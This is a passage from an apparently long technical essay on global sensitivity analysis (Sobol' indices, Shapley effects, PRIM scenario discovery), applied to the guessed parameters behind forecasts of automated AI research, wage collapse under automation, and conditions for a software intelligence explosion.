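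Only a total index near zero therefore justifies fixing a parameter, and how near depends on the error the modeller can accept. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for stochastic chemical kinetics* (2013) shows that if the modeller fixes an independent input at a value drawn at random from its distribution, the expected squared error is 2Tᵢ times the output's variance, where Tᵢ is the input's total index. With a total index of 0.01, the expected squared error is 2% of the variance, which means a typical error of 14% of the standard deviation. *Derivative-based global sensitivity analysis for models with high-dimensional inputs and functional outputs* (2019) gives 2T as an upper bound on the average error when the output is a curve, such as a path of growth over time.

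These figures are averages, and fixing a parameter at an unlucky value can cause a much larger error. According to Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables*, no value can bring the squared error, as a share of the variance, below Tᵢ. Fixing the doubling time in the doublings example would therefore cause a squared error of at least 12% of the variance. Small errors from fixing several parameters can also add up. If the inputs are independent, the total index of a group is at most the sum of its members' total indices, so ten parameters with indices of 0.01 could together account for up to 10% of the variance.

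### Correlated inputs

The indices are harder to interpret if the inputs are correlated. Suppose the logarithms of the two inputs in the doublings example have a correlation of +0.5, and the output is the logarithm of the years, so that the model is a sum. The first-order indices are then 0.94 for the number of doublings and 0.48 for the doubling time. They add up to more than 1 because learning the value of one input also reveals something about the other. This leaves less to learn from the second input once the first is known, so the total indices, 0.52 and 0.06, add up to less than 1.

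Shapley effects solve this accounting problem with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Imagine that the modeller learns the inputs one after another and credits each with the share of variance that disappears when it becomes known. An input's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders:

Shᵢ = Σ [|u|! × (k − |u| − 1)! / k!] × [c(u and i) − c(u)]

The sum runs over every set u of inputs that leaves out i, |u| is the number of inputs in the set, and c(u) is the share of variance explained by knowing those inputs. With two inputs, each Shapley effect is the average of the input's first-order and total indices, because the input comes first in half of the orderings and last in the other half. The Shapley effects in the example are 0.73 and 0.27, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 without the correlation. Shapley effects are never negative and always add up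 to 1.

Shapley effects reflect an input's correlations with other inputs as well as its own influence on the output. In an example from Iooss and Prieur, the model uses only X₁, but X₂ has a Shapley effect of 0.32 because its correlation with X₁ is 0.8. A Shapley effect near zero is more informative, because it means the input contributes little through either interactions or correlations. Iooss and Prieur accept this as grounds for fixing the input at a constant value.

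Small total indices are a less reliable guide when inputs are correlated. In a model with five correlated inputs, Hart and Gremaud found total indices of 0.0087 and 0.0196 for two of them, but 0.4228 for the pair. Either one could be dropped with little loss of accuracy because the other inputs carried much of the same information, but dropping both caused a much larger loss. A modeller who wants to fix several correlated parameters therefore has to calculate the total index of the whole group. Hart and Gremaud also advise against replacing a correlated input with its overall average, and suggest using its average given the values of the other inputs.

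Shapley effects need even more computation than Sobol' indices. Iooss and Prieur reduce the computation by fitting a fast statistical approximation to a limited number of model runs and analysing the approximation instead of the model. On a standard test function with three inputs, 200 runs gave an approximation accurate enough to estimate the effects, but the estimates quickly became less precise with 100 or 50 runs.

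### Searching for the conditions behind an outcome

A planner may care less about overall variance than about what would have to be true for a milestone to arrive within two years. Planners can use scenario discovery to answer this kind of question. Bryant describes it in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* as using algorithms to find plausible conditions under which a policy may fail, so that decision-makers can hedge against them.

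The analyst runs the model many times with different inputs and marks the runs that produced the outcome of interest. A common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), then starts with a box that contains every run and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one edge, so that marked runs make up a growing share of what is left. The box's density is the share of its runs that are marked, and its coverage is the share of all marked runs that it contains. Trimming tends to raise density and lower coverage, and the analyst chooses where to stop.

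EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* demonstrates this on data from a 2010 energy paper by Bryant and Robert Lempert. Of 882 runs, 89 were of interest. PRIM found a box defined by only three of the nine inputs: a limited supply of biomass, a high backstop price for it, and demand that responds weakly to price. The box contained 95 runs, of which 68 were of interest. Its density was therefore 72%, compared with 10% among all runs, and its coverage was 76%. PRIM then searched for a second box to account for the other 21 runs of interest but found none that met the threshold.

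Boxes are easy to describe but don't suit every pattern. The largest values of Y = X₁ × X₂ occur when the inputs are both strongly positive or both strongly negative, and no dense box can include both corners. PRIM also works poorly when a model has many inputs and each run takes a lot of computation. Arzamasov (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, trained a statistical model on the available runs and used it to label many more points for PRIM, which reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average. Another algorithm, CART, uses a decision tree to split the input space into separate regions. According to *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025), CART often has better coverage and density, but studies have generally found PRIM more useful for policy analysis.

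### Different ranges give different rankings

All of these methods except the bare derivative require the modeller to choose a range for each input, and that choice can determine the ranking. In the doublings example with independent inputs, the number of doublings accounts for 90% of the variance in the logarithm of the years. If the log standard deviation of the number of doublings were 0.1 instead of 0.6, its share would fall to 20% and the doubling time would rank first. The shape of the distribution matters too. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions changed the order of the indices.

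Modellers can test whether a ranking of parameters holds under somewhat different input distributions, within the chosen ranges, without running the model again. Hart and Gremaud give the existing runs new weights, as if the inputs had come from those distributions, and recalculate the sensitivity indices. The test cannot show the effect of values outside the chosen ranges, because no run used them, so Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with wide intervals.

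The ranges for weakly measured parameters are largely judgements, and the sensitivity indices that Tadepalli calculates for AI progress depend on these ranges as much as any other indices do. In the extreme case of a fixed parameter, the range has no width, so the index is zero and the analysis will never show the parameter to be a cause of uncertainty, however much it matters in reality.

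## How far do guessed parameters move the date at which AI automates its own research?

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has 33 parameters, and one of them can move its first major milestone by about twenty years. That milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Starting from the automated coder's date, the model then simulates AI that replaces the researchers as well, followed by superintelligence. The dates below show how strongly the model responds to its inputs, but they are no longer the project's current forecasts, which it has revised several times since December 2025.

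### From task lengths to a date

The simplest method is to extend METR's time-horizon trend, guess what horizon an automated coder needs, and see when the trend reaches it. The project starts from this method but considers it incomplete, because growth in computing power may slow, AI may speed up its own development, and later doublings of the time horizon may be easier than earlier ones.

To allow for these effects, the model measures progress in effective compute. This is the computing power a company would need, using today's training methods, to train a model as good as the best ones of a given date. It equals actual training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a company with twice the hardware and methods three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. In the online discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the developers explains the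 calculation, which in outline is:

1. Take the time horizons of past AI models and estimate how effective compute grew over the same period. This turns a trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
2. Extend the trend until it reaches the time horizon that an automated coder is thought to need. The effective compute at that point is the requirement.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. It must reach 100% at the requirement and match an estimate of how much AI already helps programmers.
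4. Simulate progress from the present. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster. The automated coder arrives when effective compute meets the requirement.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values rest on data and calls the others "intuitive guesses". The time horizon in step 2 is one of the guesses. Lifland put it at about 130 years of human work, while Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the project's forecasters, put it at 3 years. The two estimates differ by more than five doublings.

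Such guesses can change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that within about three months, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. He also used new measurements to shorten his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland shortened his doubling time estimate to 4.5 months, and his median moved by a similar amount.

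### The parameter that decides whether doublings get easier

The "doubling difficulty growth factor" sets how the proportional increase in effective compute needed to double the time horizon changes from one doubling to the next. The increase stays the same if the factor is 1, shrinks with each doubling if it is below 1, and grows if it is above 1.

The effect is easiest to see if we ignore the feedback from AI to research. If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes g times as long as the one before, then n doublings take d × (1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g) months, or d × n if g is 1. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes 5.5 months. A horizon of one working year is 11 doublings away, and a horizon of 130 working years is 18 doublings away.

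| Growth factor | Time to a 1-year horizon | Time to a 130-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 | 5.0 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.1 | 8.5 years | 20.9 years |

The effect of the required horizon depends strongly on the factor. With a factor of 0.9, disagreement about the horizon hardly changes the date, because even infinitely many doublings take only 55 months. With a factor of 1.1, the same disagreement moves the date by more than twelve years. Testing the required horizon alone, with the factor held at 0.9, would therefore make the horizon look unimportant.

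The full model is similarly sensitive. Kwa, writing for METR, reports that the growth factor can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. When Kokotajlo set the factor to 1 and kept his other parameters unchanged, his date moved from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, the date moved back to 2030.

Different beliefs about the parameters can also lead to nearly the same date. In one test in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, raising the growth factor to 0.99 on the project's website put the automated coder in January 2040. Raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months instead put it in December 2039. Both changes work by raising the effective compute requirement, so a forecaster who knew the right requirement would not need to know either parameter.

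The project argues for a factor below 1 on the grounds that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. Under steady exponential growth, the time horizon is always finite, so AI systems would never reach that point. Kwa agrees this is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth at some stage. But it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are both consistent with it.

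Recent data are also inconclusive. The time horizon has grown faster since 2024, as one would expect if doublings were getting easier. But Kokotajlo thought it more likely that AI companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and could not keep expanding it at that pace. Scores on other benchmarks had also begun rising faster, although nobody expected them to follow the same kind of accelerating curve.

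More measurements would help with short tasks, but METR regards its estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa gave the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or about three and a half doublings. For very long tasks, the time horizon is also poorly defined. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might need as much feedback from a manager as a human employee would, or none. Kwa points out that there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks involving repeated interaction with a person. Somebody would have to choose a definition before anyone could measure the growth factor at that length.

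### What the sensitivity analysis found

The project's developers published a sensitivity analysis that one of them calls "basic". According to Kwa's summary in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the date of the automated coder is very sensitive to three parameters: the growth factor, the current doubling time and the required time horizon. All three belong to the time-horizon trend. The model's detailed treatment of labour, experiments and computing power affects this date less than these parameters do.

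Other parameters matter most in the later stages. The time from automated coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, improves with effective compute. It is also sensitive to how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour. Kwa attributes this sensitivity mainly to that parameter's wide input range, which has a 90% interval of 2.0 to 201.

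### A model with eight parameters

Kwa responded with a model that does not use the time horizon at all. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln H])

S is software efficiency and S′ is its rate of increase. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The first equation, a version of the Jones equation from the first section, divides L by 1 − f because people work only on the remaining tasks. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how much harder software improvements become as efficiency rises.

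The second equation turns effective compute, C × S, into automation. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is the speed of automation, meaning how quickly f rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Kwa describes the inputs as follows:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
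| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026, f | 25% to 50% |
| Labour share, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa draws the inputs independently from triangular distributions, in which values near a chosen peak are more likely than values near the ends. The median date for 99% automation of AI research is mid-2032. By 2035, AI companies produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research in most simulations, even though AI never automates the last fraction of the work.

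Diminishing returns and the speed of automation affect the date most. In the equations, going from 50% to 99% automation takes a 99^(1/v)-fold increase in effective compute, which is about 1,000-fold if 1/v is 1.5 and about 240 million-fold if it is 4.2. At Kwa's starting pace, effective compute grows 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6). If that pace held, the two increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. The starting share of automated tasks matters less, since starting at 25% instead of 50% would add 0.6 to 1.8 years.

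The growth rate of software efficiency, S, equals research output divided by S^β, so returns diminish faster when β is higher. Once efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, maintaining the original growth rate takes about 8 times the original research output if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times if β is 1. METR reports that a β of 0.9 still delays the median date only to 2034. Slow automation delays it to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and a high β.

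The labour share determines how much automation helps, but it has little effect on the date because labour and computing power both grow quickly. If the labour available for each remaining task and the computing power both grow 100-fold, research output grows by 100^α × 100^ζ = 100^(α + ζ), so only the sum of the exponents matters. In Kwa's simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, labour per remaining task and computing power do grow at about the same rate. If chip production stalled while automation continued, the split between the exponents would matter a great deal.

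### What the simple model leaves out

Kwa deliberately made some simplifications that slow progress. In the simple model, AI never reaches full automation, automated tasks cannot make up for a shortage of work on tasks that are not automated, and capability has no accelerating trend beyond what the inputs produce. The treatment of labour and computing power favours faster progress, because either can replace the other more easily than in the larger model. The simple model also has no separate measure of research taste and no feedback from the wider economy.

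Kwa's inputs are educated guesses too, and the description gives no range for some of them. It lists software efficiency as growing 5-fold a year, although Kwa names the measurement of this progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind the forecast. If the simulations hold that figure fixed, the sensitivity analysis cannot show how much it matters.

Assuming independence probably also makes the band too narrow. Since AI automated very little research before 2025, suppose it could do 10% of the tasks at the start of that year and effective compute then grew 13-fold. If the share reached 25% by January 2026, the second equation gives a 1/v of about 2.3. If it reached 50%, 1/v would be about 1.2, which is below Kwa's range. A high share in January 2026 therefore suggests fast automation, and both bring the date forward. Independent draws will too often pair a high share with slow automation,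 and their effects on the date will partly cancel.

Kwa argues that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This claim is more confident than the evidence allows, because the 2036 limit depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters v and β. Kwa also built and described the model behind it in about 15 hours and does not put much weight on its exact dates.

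### Measuring the speed-up

The strongest reason to prefer Kwa's approach is that its most important inputs describe things people can observe. In the simple model, automating a share f of tasks makes researchers 1/(1 − f) times as productive, so 25% to 50% automation means a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. Researchers can estimate that speed-up, or "uplift", with randomised trials, records of how people use coding agents, or surveys of AI company staff. Repeating these studies would show how fast automation is advancing, whereas nobody can measure a 130-year time horizon in this way.

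Kwa expected even rough uplift estimates to give much narrower ranges than the time horizon. The AI Futures Project came to favour uplift as well, and in its Q2.5 2026 update it described a model with three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1 (the extra productivity from AI) doubles at a constant rate:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

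Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Reaching the required uplift would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the required uplift were 32, the median value in the full model, the date would move by less than four months. By comparison, raising the required time horizon from 1 year to 130 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months even at Kokotajlo's faster pace of four months each, so Kwa's remedy works well for this parameter.

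Current uplift is much harder to estimate. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, the geometric mean was 4 times. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, raising current uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the automated coder from 44 months away to 13.

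The doubling time is uncertain too. Anthropic's surveys show uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so part of the increase may come from the change in sample and method. The project estimated about 3.5 months after adjusting for an unusually capable new model, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues.

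A range of 13 to 44 months is still far narrower than 2028 to 2049, although it reflects uncertainty in only one input. More importantly, a better study could narrow it further. Forecasts from uplift, time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which the project's forecasters found encouraging. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

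### Do more parameters make a forecast better?

Adding detail to a model often widens its forecast. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) examines models that have no data to check their results against, as is also the case for forecasts of fully automated AI research. Across more than two million artificial models built from 13 kinds of equation, uncertainty tended to rise with the number of influential parameters (those with a total index above 0.05) and with how far the output depended on interactions between parameters. Extra parameters did not always widen the results, and interactions were an important part of the effect.

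In one practical example, Puy and colleagues follow radioactive material as it leaks from a waste store through a surrounding buffer and the ground into drinking water. The number of influential parameters rises from one to six, and the uncertainty grows at every stage. They therefore suggest that regulators limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer, because it is easier to predict than the dose people receive. The AI Futures Model is a similar chain of stages, and Kokotajlo trusts its date for the automated coder more than its account of what happens afterwards.

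But a narrow result can also come from leaving something out. Puy and colleagues calculated how much water farmers need for irrigation. One step is to estimate evaporation from a reference crop. There are about 50 equations for this, and two of the most popular can differ by a factor of two or more. When the researchers chose at random between those two in each run, the output became much more uncertain than with either equation alone, though the choice added only one influential parameter. A modeller who used just one equation would have had a narrower forecast without knowing any more about evaporation.

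Kwa made a choice of this kind by excluding accelerating capability growth. The two models' medians are less than two years apart. Lifland's inputs give late 2030 for the automated coder, and Kwa's give mid-2032 for 99% automation of AI research. The late ends are much further apart, since Lifland's 90th percentile from the model was 2062, whereas most of the simulations Kwa shows reach 99% automation by the early to mid-2030s. The comparison is rough because the milestones differ, but the similar medians are no evidence that the simpler model's range is the right width.

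The argument for the larger model is that readers can see and change assumptions that are hidden in a smaller one. It also covers questions the smaller one cannot, such as how research taste affects progress after coding is automated. Kwa argues that large models are harder to understand, more sensitive to modelling assumptions and more prone to overfitting (matching accidents in the data). The simple model is the better starting point for estimating the date of automation, because readers can trace its result to two main inputs and look for evidence on them. Its band should still be wider than Kwa's ranges imply, because its equations leave out the growth factor and progress could accelerate or slow down in ways the remaining parameters do not cover.

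## How much depends on the hardest tasks left to automate?

The speed of automation in Kwa's simple model, v, is an assumption about how hard the last tasks are to automate. Once AI can do most of the work, the share left for people falls as a power of effective compute, with v as the exponent. A low v means that much of the work is very hard to automate. Economists use the same kind of assumption in models of wages and growth, where it can change the outcome as well as the date.

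### Wages and the shape of the tail

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide human work into small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, involves recalling theories, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. They order the tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computing power a machine would need. Either capital (which includes machines) or labour can do tasks below a threshold of complexity that rises over time, and only people can do those above it. In their model, the economy needs every kind of task, and more of one is a poor substitute for another.

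Wages then depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. As machines take over tasks, workers crowd into the ones that remain. Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task. With K units of capital and L units of labour, this holds until the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L). From then on, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, K starts at 4.6 and L is 1, so without further investment the wage collapses when machines can do 82% of tasks. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4, which would fall to 0.5. Investment postpones the collapse by raising K.

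Whether investment can keep up depends on the tail. In the "business-as-usual" scenario, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, in which the share of tasks more complex than x is x^(−a). This tail never ends, so some work always remains for people, and it is thicker when a is smaller. If the threshold rises at a rate g, the share of tasks not yet automated shrinks at a rate of a × g. Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameter values give three possible long-run outcomes:

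| Rate at which the remaining share shrinks (a × g) | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| Up to 9% a year | 2 × a × g |
| 9% to 18% a year | 2 × (18% − a × g) |
| Above 18% a year | None, after a collapse |

The business-as-usual scenario assumes that the share of tasks left to automate shrinks by 1% a year, so wages grow by 2% a year. But the same tail can produce a different outcome if computing power grows faster. If a is 0.2 and computing power doubles every two years, the remaining share shrinks at 7% a year and wages grow by 14%. If computing power doubles every six months, as it did in leading AI systems for about a decade, the remaining share shrinks at 28% a year and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh give the condition for wages to rise forever as a thick enough tail in one version of their abstract, and as slow enough automation in the National Bureau of Economic Research version.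 The two conditions are equivalent because only the product of a and g, the growth rate of computing power, matters.

The tail might also have an end, since human brains have finite computing capacity. Automation would then eventually cover every task, and wages would collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise a little before they collapse, and in the five-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. A fourth scenario combines a rapid burst of automation with a long tail of tasks that people keep, for legal or cultural reasons, for example. Wages at first collapse much as they do in the five-year scenario, so an observer in year 4 could not tell from wages which of the two was under way. In the fourth scenario, wages start to recover around year 9, once investment has caught up.

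According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the scenarios, the main difference between them is the distribution of task complexity. That holds only within this set of equations, and a modeller who varied only the tail of the distribution would miss two other results. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though the tail is as thick as before. When they instead let automation speed up technological progress, wages can rise along with output even after labour is no longer scarce.

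### Automation curves that agree at first

We can learn little about the hardest tasks to automate from data on automation so far. *GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, makes this problem explicit. It links investment in AI to automation and economic growth, and its users choose how the share of tasks AI can do depends on effective compute. By default, this share starts at 10%. Above a certain level of effective compute, it rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%.

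The default requirement for full automation is 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is currently growing by about five orders of magnitude a decade. At that pace, it would take about 16 years to cross the eight orders of magnitude in the range, although the pace in the model depends on investment and on progress in hardware and software.

An optional part of GATE makes the investor, an imaginary planner who decides how much the whole economy spends on AI, uncertain about the curve. The planner considers several curves that are identical until they level off, all but one of them below full automation. Suppose there are four, with ceilings of 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and the planner gives each a probability of 25%. New data don't change these probabilities until AI can do more than 40% of tasks. The planner then discards the first curve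 and gives each of the others a probability of one-third. The planner knows that full automation is possible only after automation passes 80%.

Doubt about the last tasks can affect the forecast long before anyone tries to automate them. A planner who fears that these tasks will limit progress may invest less or later, delaying automation even if the limit does not exist.

However, the option does not produce a forecast band that includes a permanent ceiling on automation, because the true curve reaches 100% in every simulation. GATE's developers kept this assumption because they mainly wanted to study the transition to full automation. Since the option varies only the planner's beliefs, a forecaster who shares the planner's doubts would need to draw the true curve at random as well.

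### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

In October 2026, Tadepalli applied the idea of a long tail to AI research to find out when software progress alone could cause an intelligence explosion. The model holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed. AI progress can then speed up research by raising capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks).

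An explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. At Tadepalli's baseline values, even unlimited computing power could raise output only about 6-fold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, AI spreads the same computing power over more tasks, and the supply of automated research labour doesn't grow.

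Tadepalli expresses the conditions as two "returns", both of which must exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The first ratio compares the growth of efficiency, g_ν, with the growth of research labour, g_R, over recent years. If efficiency more than doubled each time the cumulative research input doubled, then AI systems that supply the research labour themselves will gain more from each round of progress than the next round requires. The second ratio makes the same comparison for the limit that human-only tasks place on research output. Its numerator is the rate at which software progress shrinks the human-only share of the work. The elasticity σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for too little on another. If σ is low, the human-only tasks limit research output more, and their share has to shrink faster.

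| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 (2.5-fold a year) | 0.42 to 2.02 |
| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 (2.4-fold a year) | 0.64 to 1.15 |
| Time-horizon growth, g_h | 1.93 (doubling in 131 days) | 1.57 to 2.36 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

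The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 0.92 means growth by a factor of e^0.92 a year.

"Computing power" here means only what is used to run AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power that experiments need, but acknowledges that a shortage of it could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

### The tail index

The tail index k describes how working hours in AI research are spread over tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli assumes that, for large T, the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), again a Pareto tail. If AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the work left for people by 2^(−k). Going from 50% to 99% automation cuts that work by a factor of 50, so it takes log₂(50)/k doublings.

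| Tail index k | Remaining work automated per doubling | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Time at 131 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 10.9 | 3.9 years |
| 1.31 | 60% | 4.3 | 1.5 years |
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.0 | 1.1 years |

The difference in time horizon is even greater. If AI can do half the work once its horizon is 8 hours, 99% automation requires about 65 hours when k is 1.87, 160 hours when it is 1.31, and more than seven working years when it is 0.52. The times in the table also assume that computing power keeps growing. If only the 46% of growth that Tadepalli attributes to software continued, the times would more than double, unless research sped up.

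The evidence for k is thin. Tadepalli estimates it from 96 METR tasks whose lengths come from timed human attempts. Only 15 of these take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. Fitting only the tasks above four hours gives a k of 1.31, but lowering the cutoff to two hours gives 0.73, and lowering it to one hour gives 0.52. If the tail were exactly Pareto, the estimate would not change systematically with the cutoff.

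Part of the rise may come from long tasks missing from the sample. METR's collection includes 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but only five of them have measured lengths. When a sample lacks the longest tasks, the tail looks thinner than it is and the estimate of k is too high. The top of the range has a similar problem, because it comes from a study in which METR asked software developers for tasks of at most two hours.

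Tadepalli also fits a tail to GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and gets 1.34. This is close to the baseline k of 1.31, but Tadepalli warns that the two are not directly comparable, because the GDPval figure is based on the number of tasks and k is based on hours of work. Long tasks make up a larger share of hours than of tasks, and in an exact Pareto tail the index for hours is lower by exactly 1. GDPval would then imply a k of 0.34, which is below Tadepalli's whole range. At that value, going from 50% to 99% would take about 17 doublings, or six years. GDPval therefore doesn't support the baseline, though it is weak evidence about k because most of its tasks have little to do with AI research.

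### From a certain yes to 49%

With every input at its baseline, the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86 = 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45. Both exceed 1, so the model produces an explosion. Reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would reverse that result, but the result alone doesn't show how fragile it is.

Tadepalli then drew all six inputs independently from their ranges 200,000 times. The results were:

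| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 95% intervals run from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the capability returns, so either condition could fail. Efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since its returns are lower than the capability returns in 80% of draws.

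When the inputs vary, the median capability returns are 2.01, compared with 3.45 at baseline, because the baseline values of k and σ lie towards the favourable end of their ranges. The median draws are about 0.99 for k and 0.42 for σ. The fixed calculation therefore left out the uncertainty and gave a more optimistic estimate of capability than the ranges support.

The 49% is the share of draws from distributions "chosen to span the published evidence", and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. That evidence is noisy and describes past AI development. The choice of distribution for efficiency shows how much the figure depends on judgement. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of four estimates of efficiency growth. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 a year, based on the falling price of running AI models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The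 other half is split equally between 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09, which come from studies of the computing power needed for training. Centring the distribution on 1.17 with the same spread would make the efficiency condition hold in about 76% of draws instead of 56%.

The range for efficiency is also too narrow for the evidence. The lowest estimate, 0.09, is far below the simulated range of 0.42 to 2.02. Tadepalli sets the width by averaging the error margins of the individual estimates, which ignores how much the estimates differ from each other. The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, but the top of the simulated range is only about five times the bottom.

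### Why the tail index can't simply be fixed

Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An input's first-order index is the share of variance that would vanish if that input alone became known. The index is 0.45 for efficiency growth, 0.11 for research labour growth, 0.02 each for k and σ, 0.01 for the software share, and 0.00 for time-horizon growth. Learning every input except efficiency growth would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 76% is efficiency growth's total index, which includes both its effect alone and its interactions with other inputs.

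There is a strong case for measuring efficiency better, because explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws where efficiency grows slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it grows fastest.

The index for k is low because k has little effect on whether an explosion occurs. An explosion only requires capability returns above 1, and with the other inputs at baseline, the returns are still 1.37 when k is at the bottom of its range. A one-at-a-time test would therefore find that k has no effect at all on whether an explosion occurs. But k does affect the dates, which depend directly on how fast people's share of the work shrinks. In the table of dates, varying k changes the time between 50% and 99% automation from about one year to four.

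In Korinek and Suh's wage model, too, a large change in the tail may leave the answer the same. The tail index k and the time-horizon trend together imply that the human-only share shrinks at a logarithmic rate of 1.0 to 3.6 a year. Wages in the model's calibration collapse at any rate above 0.18. If the whole economy followed this trend, wages would collapse at every k in Tadepalli's range, and avoiding a collapse would require a k below about 0.09. This is not a forecast for wages, because METR's tasks are mostly software and research work and businesses may adopt AI slowly.

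A first-order index of 0.02 still does not justify holding k constant, because the index leaves out interactions and k interacts with σ. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.61, capability returns are about 1.7 when k is 1.31 and about 0.7 when k is 0.52, so whether the condition holds depends on k.

Only a total index near zero would justify fixing k, but Tadepalli reports only first-order indices. The published input distributions imply a total index of roughly 0.16, so redrawing k while keeping the other five inputs would change the answer in about 8% of runs. The result would also depend on the value chosen for k. By the same calculation, fixing it at 1.31 raises the share of explosions from 49% to about 56%, the most that the efficiency condition allows, while fixing it at 0.52 lowers the share to about 31%.

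### Many researchers at once

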